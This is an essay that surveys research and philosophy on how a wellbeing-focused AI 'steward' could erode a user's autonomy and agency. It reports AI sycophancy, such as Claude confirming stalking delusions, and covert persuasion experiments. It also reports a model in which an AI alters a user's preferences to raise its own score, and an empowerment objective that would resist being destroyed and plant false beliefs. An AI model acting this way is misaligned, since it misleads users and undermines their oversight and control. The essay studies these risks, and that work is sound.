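Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want every provider of language models to offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term wellbeing. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is pleasant to hear and harmless the first time, but after several weeks of such answers the user may still not have faced the facts. Anderson and colleagues would follow up days or weeks later to find out whether people felt less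 regret, saw their situation more clearly and had made progress towards their goals. They would also use established questionnaires, including the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.

They suggest three kinds of training signal. The easiest is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. A second model could learn to predict the outcome from part of a conversation. The hardest is to compare whole conversations by their results and prefer the ones that left people with less regret.

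Laukkonen and colleagues want to test whether a model can reason well about moral conflicts while allowing for several defensible answers. They would then follow users over long periods, recording autonomy, skill and resilience as well as mood and loneliness. Because such studies are slow, the researchers also suggest early signs, such as whether people feel more capable and more in charge of their lives, and whether the system provides "scaffolded success," helping someone finish a task while building that person's skills to do it alone next time.

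Of these measures, scaffolded success seems the hardest to fake, because anyone can check it by taking the help away. If Ada can still do her accounts when the steward is switched off, she has learned something. The other measures have the weaknesses already described. Lowered expectations can raise a life satisfaction score a month later as easily as on the day, and a skilful manipulator can make people feel in charge. Regret is a particularly awkward target, because someone the steward has gently talked out of opening a bakery will never know what it would have been like, and so may never regret it.

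Both papers take the charge of paternalism seriously. In response, Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose between a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to give brief reasons for disagreeing, based on evidence or the user's own stated goals, and the user could overrule it or easily leave the mode. They admit that opting in does not remove all paternalism, since defaults, labels and screen design can still steer people, and they want someone to audit those too.

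Laukkonen and colleagues also want users to choose their system's aims, but they put more weight on having many providers. They think any central attempt to define the good life will end in paternalism or authoritarianism, so they propose a market in which communities and companies offer different sets of values to run on top of a shared model. For instance, a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. They leave open when, if ever, a system may resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of the user's long-term flourishing.

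These are good answers for a chatbot, because a user who dislikes the coach can close the window and the coach has no other power over them. A steward that controlled the banks would also have to promise that Ada could turn off its advice and still get her loan on the same terms as anyone else.

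## Autonomy: comforting lies, hidden steering and altered desires

A steward could leave Ada free to spend her savings, accept her every refusal, and still reduce her autonomy by shaping the beliefs and wishes she acted on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* entry, nearly everyone agrees that brainwashing and addiction undermine autonomy, but it is very hard to say how they differ from ordinary influences. A kind and skilful steward would mostly use the disputed influences between these extremes, which people either never notice or come to welcome.

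### What makes a wish one's own

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew attention to people's desires about their own desires. One addict craves a drug and wishes he didn't, so when he takes it he acts on a desire he rejects. Another has the same craving but is delighted with it. If it faded, he would do whatever he could to get it back. On accounts of autonomy that follow Frankfurt, the second addict's craving is his own because he endorses it.

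The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out the main objection. If someone has manipulated Ada, the manipulation may also have shaped her endorsement. Asking whether she endorses that endorsement raises the same problem, because the manipulation may have shaped her answer to that too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describe two ways of repairing the account. Gerald Dworkin, in his early work, held that a man who identifies with his motives still lacks autonomy if other people have influenced him so decisively that the identification is not really his. John Christman thinks someone acts autonomously on a desire only if she would not reject it after reflecting on how it arose. If Ada learned to love baking in her grandmother's kitchen, she would probably be pleased to remember it, but she might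 be horrified to find out that a flour company had paid her favourite teacher to encourage her.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), argued that an autonomous life also depends on a person's circumstances. It requires the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagined a man stuck in a pit with just enough food to stay alive, whose only choices are trivial, such as when to eat and whether to scratch his ear. He also imagined a woman alone on an island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so she can think only about escape. Both make choices, but neither has an adequate range of options. By Raz's standard, a steward could reduce Ada's autonomy without interfering with her mind, by leaving her only trivial choices, such as the colour of her curtains.

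Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, divides autonomy into two values, sovereignty and non-alienation. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it, and non-alienation if her own deep commitments determine how it turns out. The two usually go together. But suppose Ada is deeply committed to saving for the bakery and orders an expensive car in a weak moment. If the steward cancels the order, her life fits her commitments better, but she loses the last word. An instruction to "promote autonomy" would therefore be dangerously vague, because a steward could follow it by overruling people for the sake of their own values.

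### Comforting lies

Suppose Ada's bakery closes after two years because customers disliked her bread, and she asks the steward why it failed. The steward could lie and blame the new supermarket, and there is a decent case for doing so. With the shop gone, nothing seems to depend on the answer, and the truth might hurt her for years. Friends tell lies like this, and people often forgive them.

Frankfurt's account gives little reason to object to the lie, because the lie leaves Ada's desires unchanged. Non-alienation better explains what she loses. If she cares about knowing how well she bakes, the steward has let its own priorities settle something that hers should have settled. Raz's condition of independence also applies if the lie directs her later choices. It could easily do so, for example by leading her to spend the rest of her savings on a second bakery, well away from any supermarket.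 The steward can rarely be sure that an answer won't affect such choices when the person who asked has forty years left to act on it.

A steward's lies would also do more harm than a friend's, because the steward talks to everybody. Suppose 60 of every 100 people who ask about their bread bake well. If the steward is honest, each of those 60 can be sure of it. If it praises all 100 and people know that it does, each of them can still be only 60% confident that they bake well. Comforting the 40 bad bakers therefore deprives the 60 good ones of reassurance. The steward could avoid this only by keeping its policy secret, which would mean deceiving all 100 about how it gives praise.

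A harder case is a widow with advanced dementia who asks several times a day when her husband will be home. Each time she hears that he is dead, she grieves as if for the first time, and within an hour she has forgotten. She can't use the truth to plan anything or to understand her life better. A good carer might ask her what he is like, which avoids both lying to her and upsetting her. If she insisted on an answer, saying that he was out would take very little autonomy from her. This reasoning doesn't apply to Ada, who would remember the truth and could act on it.

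### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Today's chatbots seldom tell comforting lies on purpose, but they sometimes agree with people far too readily. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this and related behaviour by Claude could lead people astray. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could distort her view of reality by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It could distort her value judgement by pressing her to rank the economy above the environment when she doesn't really think so. Or it could distort her action by writing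 her comment to the council and misstating her position.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what somebody truly values, so they mostly rated the *potential* for each kind of distortion, from none to severe. The potential for reality distortion is severe when, for example, the AI confirms a delusion. For value judgements, it is severe when the user systematically hands moral judgement over to the AI, and for actions, when the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

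The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest, and software then grouped summaries of them so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats. On a test set that people had also rated, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ones. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases.

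Severe potential was rare. For reality distortion, it appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, which would be 76,000 a day at a hundred million daily conversations. The other two kinds were rarer but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common where people talked about their private lives. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% in those about health or society and culture, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up some 40% of all conversations.

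In the worst cases, Claude agreed with people's claims more often than it made up its own. It answered "CONFIRMED" to people who believed that relatives and intelligence agencies were stalking them, called absent partners "narcissistic", and wrote complete romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on when to send them. People usually asked for this and rarely pushed back.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual loss, and found that people had apparently adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions that did not fit their values in 0.018%. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude came back to say "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret. The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements, but their method only detects what people mention in the same conversation, so it would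 miss anyone who never noticed or never returned.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs, often including regret, that someone's actions or value judgements had actually gone wrong, but stayed above average when someone had come to believe something false. Approval therefore seems to fall only when people notice that something has gone wrong, so a steward that learned from approval would get no warning of the problems they missed.

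Besides using raw approval, developers often train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores to improve the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answer it scored highest from as many as 32 did little to change how often answers were disempowering. In the rated sample, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people giving ratings may have changed.

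The study's biggest limit is that it measures the potential for disempowerment, not whether people were actually disempowered. A shy man who asks Claude to write to his girlfriend may mean every word he sends, and the researchers say that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself. They also didn't compare Claude with the people its users might otherwise have asked. A friend who hears one side of a break-up will often call the absent partner a narcissist too. The study does show convincingly that people often ask for the comfort that misleads them, so a steward could do a lot of harm just by being agreeable.

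### Hidden steering

Suppose the steward thinks Ada should retire instead of opening a bakery. Every few days it puts a true story about an exhausted baker in her news, and it mentions her pension when she is tired. It never lies to her or forbids anything. After a year she gives up the idea and believes she changed her mind on her own.

The steward could stop picking stories to wear down Ada's resolve and still sort her news. Defenders of nudges would point out that it has to put the news in some order, that every order will affect her, that the stories are true, and that a daily lecture would be more annoying. These points are a fair defence of having some effect on her, but they do little to defend choosing each story because it will weaken her resolve.

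Ada now endorses her wish to retire, so the wish is autonomous on Frankfurt's account. On Christman's, it is not autonomous if she would disown it on learning how the steward had produced it. Raz would say that she has lost her independence, since manipulation subjects her will to someone else's even when it removes none of her options. Her sovereignty is hollow too, because the steward arranged what her final decision would be before she made it.

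A smoker might ask the steward to make her quit by any trick that works, and not to tell her which one. This case is harder to judge. The method is hidden and may exploit her weaknesses, but she asked for it and would probably be delighted to learn afterwards how it was done. Secrecy about the method isn't always wrong. The steward wrongs Ada because she never agreed to any steering, and it would wrong the smoker if it also changed her diet, since she only agreed to be steered away from smoking.

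### How well AI persuades people

Hidden steering by a chatbot is weak in ordinary use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an AI assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the assistant spent eight weeks covertly arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of this second group had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

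Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the answers are treated as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The effect of hidden persuasion is too small to distinguish from zero.

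The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the hidden group to encounter the argument, but 40% never did, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Too few openings can't be the whole explanation, though, because the third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, and were no more persuaded. A passing remark may just be a weak way to argue. Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

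These results are reassuring about companies that might secretly instruct their chatbots, but less so about a steward. In an earlier part of the same experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant secretly instructed either to speak well of social media or to be balanced. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.101 three weeks later. Hidden slant seems to work much better once people are discussing the subject, and Ada would raise the subject of the bakery herself. She also could not switch to another steward if hers seemed biased.

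Open persuasion by AI is already more effective in text than persuasion by expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted with an AI or a human persuader without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the British policy questions, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. These debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

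Most of the effect faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The researchers also detected no lasting effect on giving. But a steward could talk to people repeatedly, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner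 had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

This complicates the usual view that open argument respects a person's reason. The steward could hide nothing and still win an argument with Ada about the bakery by making 37 claims she had no time to weigh. The experiments do not prove that people changed their minds this way. A longer list might help Ada by making her more likely to hear the one point that matters to her. But the steward can make it more likely that such a point persuades her, rather than the number of claims, by keeping its claims accurate and few, including the best ones on the other side, and giving her a week to think.

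### Altered desires

The steward might also change what Ada wants. Suppose it could reduce her ambition over two years until she was perfectly happy with gardening and reading. She would avoid a probable failure and enjoy her days, and if she found out what it had done, she would thank it. Parents, teachers and therapists change people's desires all the time, and those people often remain grateful.

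On Frankfurt's account there is again nothing wrong, because Ada endorses her new wishes. Christman's test protects her no better. The test is whether she would reject her wishes on learning their history, but the altered Ada would be the one answering, and the steward may also have altered her opinion of such methods. A defender could reply that endorsement does not count if the influence prevented reflection altogether. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, doubts that victims of oppression typically fit that description, and the altered Ada would not fit it either, because she can still reflect as well as anyone, though with the values the steward gave her.

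Enoch argues that some sincere preferences lack full authority because injustice produced them. These are a subset of adaptive preferences, such as the low expectations of people who have never had much. If altering Ada was unjust, her contentment afterwards cannot justify it. But this requires a separate reason for calling the alteration unjust. The best reason is sovereignty, since Ada was entitled to decide what she should care about and the steward decided for her. Even if her thanks are sincere, they are not prior consent, because the steward acted before the altered woman existed to approve.

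A principle this strict can leave people worse off. Suppose a man grew up hearing that nobody would ever like him and no longer wants company. If the steward secretly made him want it, he might have forty years of friendship and never wish to go back. Many people would think he had become more himself. Even so, the steward should tell him what it believes he is missing, invite him to try an evening out, and accept that he may say no and stay lonely.

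### An AI that can change its own score

The same puzzle arises when developers train an AI to satisfy people's preferences. Most methods treat those preferences as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a formal model in which preferences change and the AI can change them.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now never wants to see them, even if he comes to believe them, but once he was a believer he would always want to see them, even if he later stopped believing. No policy is best by both sets of preferences. Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time. It loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory because he hates it, but gains 100 for each later one because he has changed. If doing nothing scores zero, the system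 breaks even at the second step and is ahead from the third onwards.

Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the altered person would be even slightly more satisfied on average, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the alteration. Suppose Ada would average 7 points a year as she is and 7.1 after losing her ambition, and that the change subtracts 5 points. The higher average makes up for that loss after 50 years, or after only five if the altered Ada averages 8.

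They then compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, and found a serious fault in each.

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | The AI can ignore every earlier objection |
| The person's at the start | The AI holds people to wishes they have outgrown |
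| Those the person would have developed without the AI | The AI cannot help people improve on that path, and may still influence them badly |
| The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | The AI may still offer clickbait, and is less capable |
| One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and the AI may still push people away from it |
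| All those the person could come to have, which must all prefer the result to inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that passes |

Ordinary training on people's ratings resembles the second row, because people rate an answer after it has influenced them. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain why chatbots flatter. They put Yudkowsky's extrapolated wishes in the seventh row.

They also point out that the same numbers can describe a different case. Suppose that instead of conspiracy theories, the system offers Bob piano lessons that he hates at first and later loves. Many people would now want the system to go ahead. So a formula based only on how satisfied each version of Bob would be cannot distinguish corruption from education.

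Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent the reasons behind people's values as well as their rankings. Such a system might be able to distinguish a change of mind that someone would endorse after further thought from a slow drift under outside influence. They call this work still mostly theoretical. Representing reasons would help a steward understand Ada, but it would not remove the puzzle, because a steward that could give her new wishes could also give her good reasons for them.

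The approach in the last row of the table is the most promising for a steward, because it takes into account Ada's present objections as well as the approval of the person she might become. Its weakness is that it often leads to doing nothing, but the systems in these examples never ask anybody. A steward could describe the change to Ada and, if she agreed, proceed in small steps that she could reverse. She might still misjudge her new life, as people do when they decide to have children or emigrate, but the mistake would at least be her own, because she had agreed to the change and could turn back.

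## Agency: when help takes over

Suppose the steward leaves Ada's desires unchanged but fulfils them before she can act. She wakes up wanting a bakery and finds one downstairs, with her name over the door, customers outside and bread in the oven. She thinks about growing herbs for the loaves, and the garden already has some. The wishes are her own, and nobody has lied to her or imposed anything on her, so she keeps her autonomy on most accounts of it. But she has lost her agency, because nothing depends on what she does. The bread would have come out just as well if she had stayed in bed.

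A steward that waited to be asked would leave her more agency, since the bakery would exist only because she had chosen to have one. But help can preserve someone's choices and still replace all of their effort. Most attempts to measure agency are much better at detecting the loss of choice than the loss of effort.

### Two dangers of strong help

A human helper can't steer every part of someone's future, so that person always has something left to do. Yudkowsky's essay *Free to Optimize* warns that a far more capable helper might leave nothing. He worries that its help could be so strong that good outcomes no longer depend on the person's own choices, and that people could trust it so much that they feel no need to use their own strength. He has seen hints of this in some children of very rich parents, who could still do a great deal but have too little reason to, given the hundred million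 dollars in their trust funds.

Yudkowsky uses money to illustrate how an outcome can stop depending on what you do. An AI predicts that you will earn $999,750 if left alone, but wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250. On one view, you made 99.975% of the money yourself. On another, your work made no difference, because if you were going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole million. He compares this AI with one that gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do.

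| What the AI does | What you have if you work | What you have if you do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Makes up any shortfall below $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Gives you a flat $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250, but it leaves you more control, because every dollar you earn still adds a dollar to what you have. Size is therefore a poor guide to how much agency help takes away. Help takes away agency when it adjusts to cancel out what the person does. If the steward guaranteed Ada exactly $40,000 a year in profit, she would no longer gain or lose by her own baking, as she still would with a $40,000 grant.

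On Yudkowsky's view, the value of help depends partly on how the helper decided to give it. This may seem odd, because a person who receives $250 and works hard sees the same events whether the AI was aiming at a million or just felt generous. Yudkowsky accepts this consequence and replies that people sometimes care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself. A reader of the essay suggested a simpler version, in which the value depends on what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less. That seems right, and Ada could ask the steward about it.

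The steward could try to avoid the danger of reliability by pretending that it might not help. Yudkowsky remarks that this has not worked well for central bankers, since banks that expect a rescue take more risks whatever officials tell them. A superintelligence might deceive people better, but he points out that people can want to steer their own lives, not merely to believe that they do. If the steward secretly sent Ada customers and let her think her bread had attracted them, she would be in much the same position as Kagan's deceived businessman.

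### Better rules instead of constant help

Yudkowsky's solution is for a superintelligence to improve the background rules of the world and otherwise leave individual lives alone. He took the idea from law. Courts follow earlier decisions partly so that people can predict how the law will treat them and plan around it, even though a judge who decided every case afresh might sometimes do better. The improved rules would have to be stable and simple enough to understand. He compares them to gravity, which makes no exceptions for individuals, so people study it and build aeroplanes that fly rather than pray for it to spare them. A steward following this proposal might make ovens that can't start fires, or wipe out a disease, but it would not arrange for Ada's shop to succeed.

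One reader doubted that such rules could be simple. A rule that protected people from serious accidents but left them free to take interesting risks might need a mind to apply it, which would put people under a mind's judgement again. Yudkowsky answered that people can predict very complicated decisions made by minds like their own, so a judge's ruling can be easier to foresee than the solution to a physics problem. He conceded that a world run by smarter-than-human minds would be less predictable even in this sense.

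A more serious objection is that the proposal allows preventable suffering. Suppose safer rivers cut drownings from 1,000 a year to 50, and the steward can foresee each of the 50. If it only changes rules, it will watch a child drown whom it could easily have saved. It would be grotesque to tell the parents that a rescue would have weakened the connection between the child's choices and their results.

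Yudkowsky's own essay usefully limits the proposal. He writes that if he were trying to cure cancer, he would not care whether he or an AI cured it. He worries about the parts of life in which doing something oneself is much of the point. Drowning is not one of these, and it ends the child's agency altogether, while Ada can still try something else if her bakery fails. The steward could also make rescue one of its rules. "Anyone drowning gets pulled out" is stable, easy to understand and the same for everyone. People who relied on it would swim more recklessly, but the steward would still rescue them.

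Cases are harder when the suffering is severe and dealing with it is also part of someone's life, as in a failing marriage or years of grief. If the steward always stepped in, it would take over too much, but always leaving people alone would be cruel. It could offer help that people can accept, refuse or stop, though some of those who suffer most will refuse.

Yudkowsky complains that the humans in the Culture, Banks's society of humans and Minds, make no real difference to what happens, and his complaint would apply even if the Minds never interfered with anyone. He compares them to the four children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who join a war that the lion Aslan could have won without them. He asks whether people wouldn't rather have the same health, long lives and wealth without any Minds around, and he doesn't think it would help to give humans small jobs that a Mind could do better in an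 instant. He would rather keep superintelligences out of the sphere in which people act, and let people become more capable at their own pace. Some of his readers said they would happily move to the Culture anyway. Ada's loaves would still depend on her there, so she would have agency in a narrow sense. Whether that agency would mean much if nobody needed her bread is a question about achievement and meaning.

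### Measuring agency in bits

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of control called empowerment. They wanted one quantity that could guide any animal or robot. Sugar is good for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and they noticed that each gives its owner more options. Counting the available actions isn't enough, because different actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results at different times.

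They therefore treated the world as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The person's action *A* is the message sent, and the state *S* that the person later observes is the message received. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *S*) is the number of bits that the later state reveals about the action. It depends on how often the person takes each action, so empowerment is the largest value it can have under any way of choosing between actions:

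*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel.

If nothing is left to chance, empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinct outcomes the person can bring about. If Ada can end the day in any of eight ways, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the same as with three independent yes-or-no choices. If the steward delivers the best of the eight whatever she does, only one outcome is possible, and she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, however good it is. In Yudkowsky's example, a person choosing whether to work has 0 bits with the AI that makes up the shortfall and 1 bit with the AI that gives a flat million.

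Chance also reduces empowerment. Suppose Ada can aim for either of two outcomes but gets the one she aimed for only 90% of the time. Her empowerment is then 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.53 bits. If she gets it only half the time, her action makes no difference, and she has 0 bits.

### Helpers that maximise empowerment

Empowerment appeals to people who build assistants because a helper can increase it without knowing what someone wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a person trapped by heavy blocks in the middle of a grid, with a helper that could move them. When the helper tried to guess the person's goal from a list that left out the real one, the person reached it in 50% to 55% of trials, because the helper sometimes put a block on top of the goal. With a helper that maximised empowerment, the person reached the goal every time. That helper was slower,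 though, and the person also succeeded every time with a helper that chose from a short list containing the real goal.

The researchers then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an automatic copilot. On average, they landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that was also rewarded for empowerment. The second copilot had learned to keep the craft steady. But when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and just hovered, because a hovering craft can still go anywhere, unlike one that has landed.

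Most important goals require commitments that close off other options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which develops a related method, warns that maximising empowerment may conflict with what a person wants when pursuing one goal limits the ability to pursue others. Marriage, children and a ten-year lease all do this. A steward that maximised Ada's empowerment might never let her spend her savings on a bakery, because the money leaves her more options than a bakery would.

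A more recent system avoids some of this by stopping when a real decision comes up. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained to write only the predictable parts of a program. The researchers took programs that people had written and used a language model to estimate how likely each next piece of text was. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 95%, 95%, 90% and 40%, and their combined probability must stay above 50%. The first three together come to about 81%, but adding the fourth lowers this to about 32%, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

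In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and afterwards deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The study was small, but the idea would suit a steward, which could do the routine work in Ada's shop and stop at choices that bakers would make differently. The main drawback is that beginners often need to practise routine work.

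Increasing one person's empowerment can also reduce someone else's. An assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager leaves the rest of the team with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) generated many small grid worlds in which an assistant learned to empower one user while a bystander pursued their own goals. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of these worlds, depending on the conditions. A steward that looked after everyone would have to decide whose options mattered most.

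### Counting options and judging their worth

Empowerment counts options regardless of their value. A choice of eight curtain colours gives Ada 3 bits, and so does a choice of eight careers. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged this with the example of an animal that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. The flash adds to the animal's empowerment whether or not it is useful.

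*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how badly maximising empowerment could mislead a helper. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three moves in which to reach one. The helper can make the goals reachable, or it can block them all and provide a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each move, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals reachable, the person can reach any of the four at any of the three moves, or reach none, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A helper that maximised empowerment would therefore block the goals and provide the switches.

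Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that would avoid this mistake. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. They raise each result to an exponent greater than one, add them up and take log₂ of the total. Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits of power, and someone who can reach none of them gets no credit for switches. The exponent favours reliable options. With an exponent of 2, which they suggest, eight goals that each have a 50% chance add up to 8 × 0.25 = 2, so they are worth 1 bit, the same as two certain goals. When they combine many people's power, they give much more weight to those who have least.

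Heitzig and Potham predict that an AI with this objective would behave well in many ways. It would offer people a manageable number of options, because people choose badly from very long lists. It would make binding commitments so that people could plan around it. It would ask for confirmation before acting on an order, and would ask once in an example where the person makes mistakes 10% of the time. It would usually let people pause it, but it would probably stop them from destroying it, since they would then lose its help for good. And it might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate ones would leave them less able to reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that these last effects are undesirable. A steward should still not deceive people this way, because autonomy is a separate value from power.

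The measure only partly solves the problem of worth, because it gives every goal on its list the same weight. If the list contained eight curtain colours and eight careers, the colours would again be worth as much as the careers. Somebody has to decide which goals to include. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw them from what large language models have learned about human goals in general, which would be better than letting the steward pick.

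Their measure also counts what people can achieve with the AI's help, so Ada would score extremely well even if she could do nothing for herself, as long as she had a steward that always obeyed her. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will start to act at random, or even against people. That would give it a reason to teach Ada to bake without it.

### A benchmark for chatbots

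Researchers can't yet calculate a person's power in an ordinary conversation, but they can check whether a chatbot does things that seem likely to support agency. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour. One AI model wrote the users' messages, and the researchers kept 500 for each behaviour. Another model scored each reply, starting at ten points and deducting some for specified faults. For example, a chatbot lost seven points for giving the answer to a student who had asked for guidance without the answer.

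| Behaviour | What the chatbot should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for important information the user has left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respect an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false claim without being asked to | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
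| Encourage learning | Guide a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models supported agency the most overall but were the worst at respecting unusual values. Newer models were not always better. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. The study's newest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, have since been replaced, so the scores don't show how current chatbots behave.

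To check the scoring, the researchers had 468 people judge 900 of the replies. The AI judge's scores agreed moderately well with the people's average (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Individual people agreed less with the average of the others (0.32). This suggests that the AI judge was at least as consistent as a typical person, and that people don't agree on what supporting agency looks like.

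Some of the standards are debatable. Chatbots lost points on important decisions because they typically hesitated and then recommended something. If Ada asks the steward whether to open the bakery, an honest recommendation with reasons leaves the decision with her, and refusing to give one would withhold something she asked for. Sturgeon and colleagues say developers should not treat the scores as a target. The tests also use single replies to invented users, so they can't show whether real people end up more or less capable.

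### What happens to people's skills

Several studies have looked at what people can do after an AI has helped them and then stopped. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that began routinely using AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some in the three months before its introduction and the rest in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

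A fall of this size would matter to patients, but the study was not a randomised trial, and other things may have changed over those months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution for this reason in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). There is also evidence against deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes that study's results as a reassuring sign. Deskilling among the doctors in the first study is plausible but has not been established.

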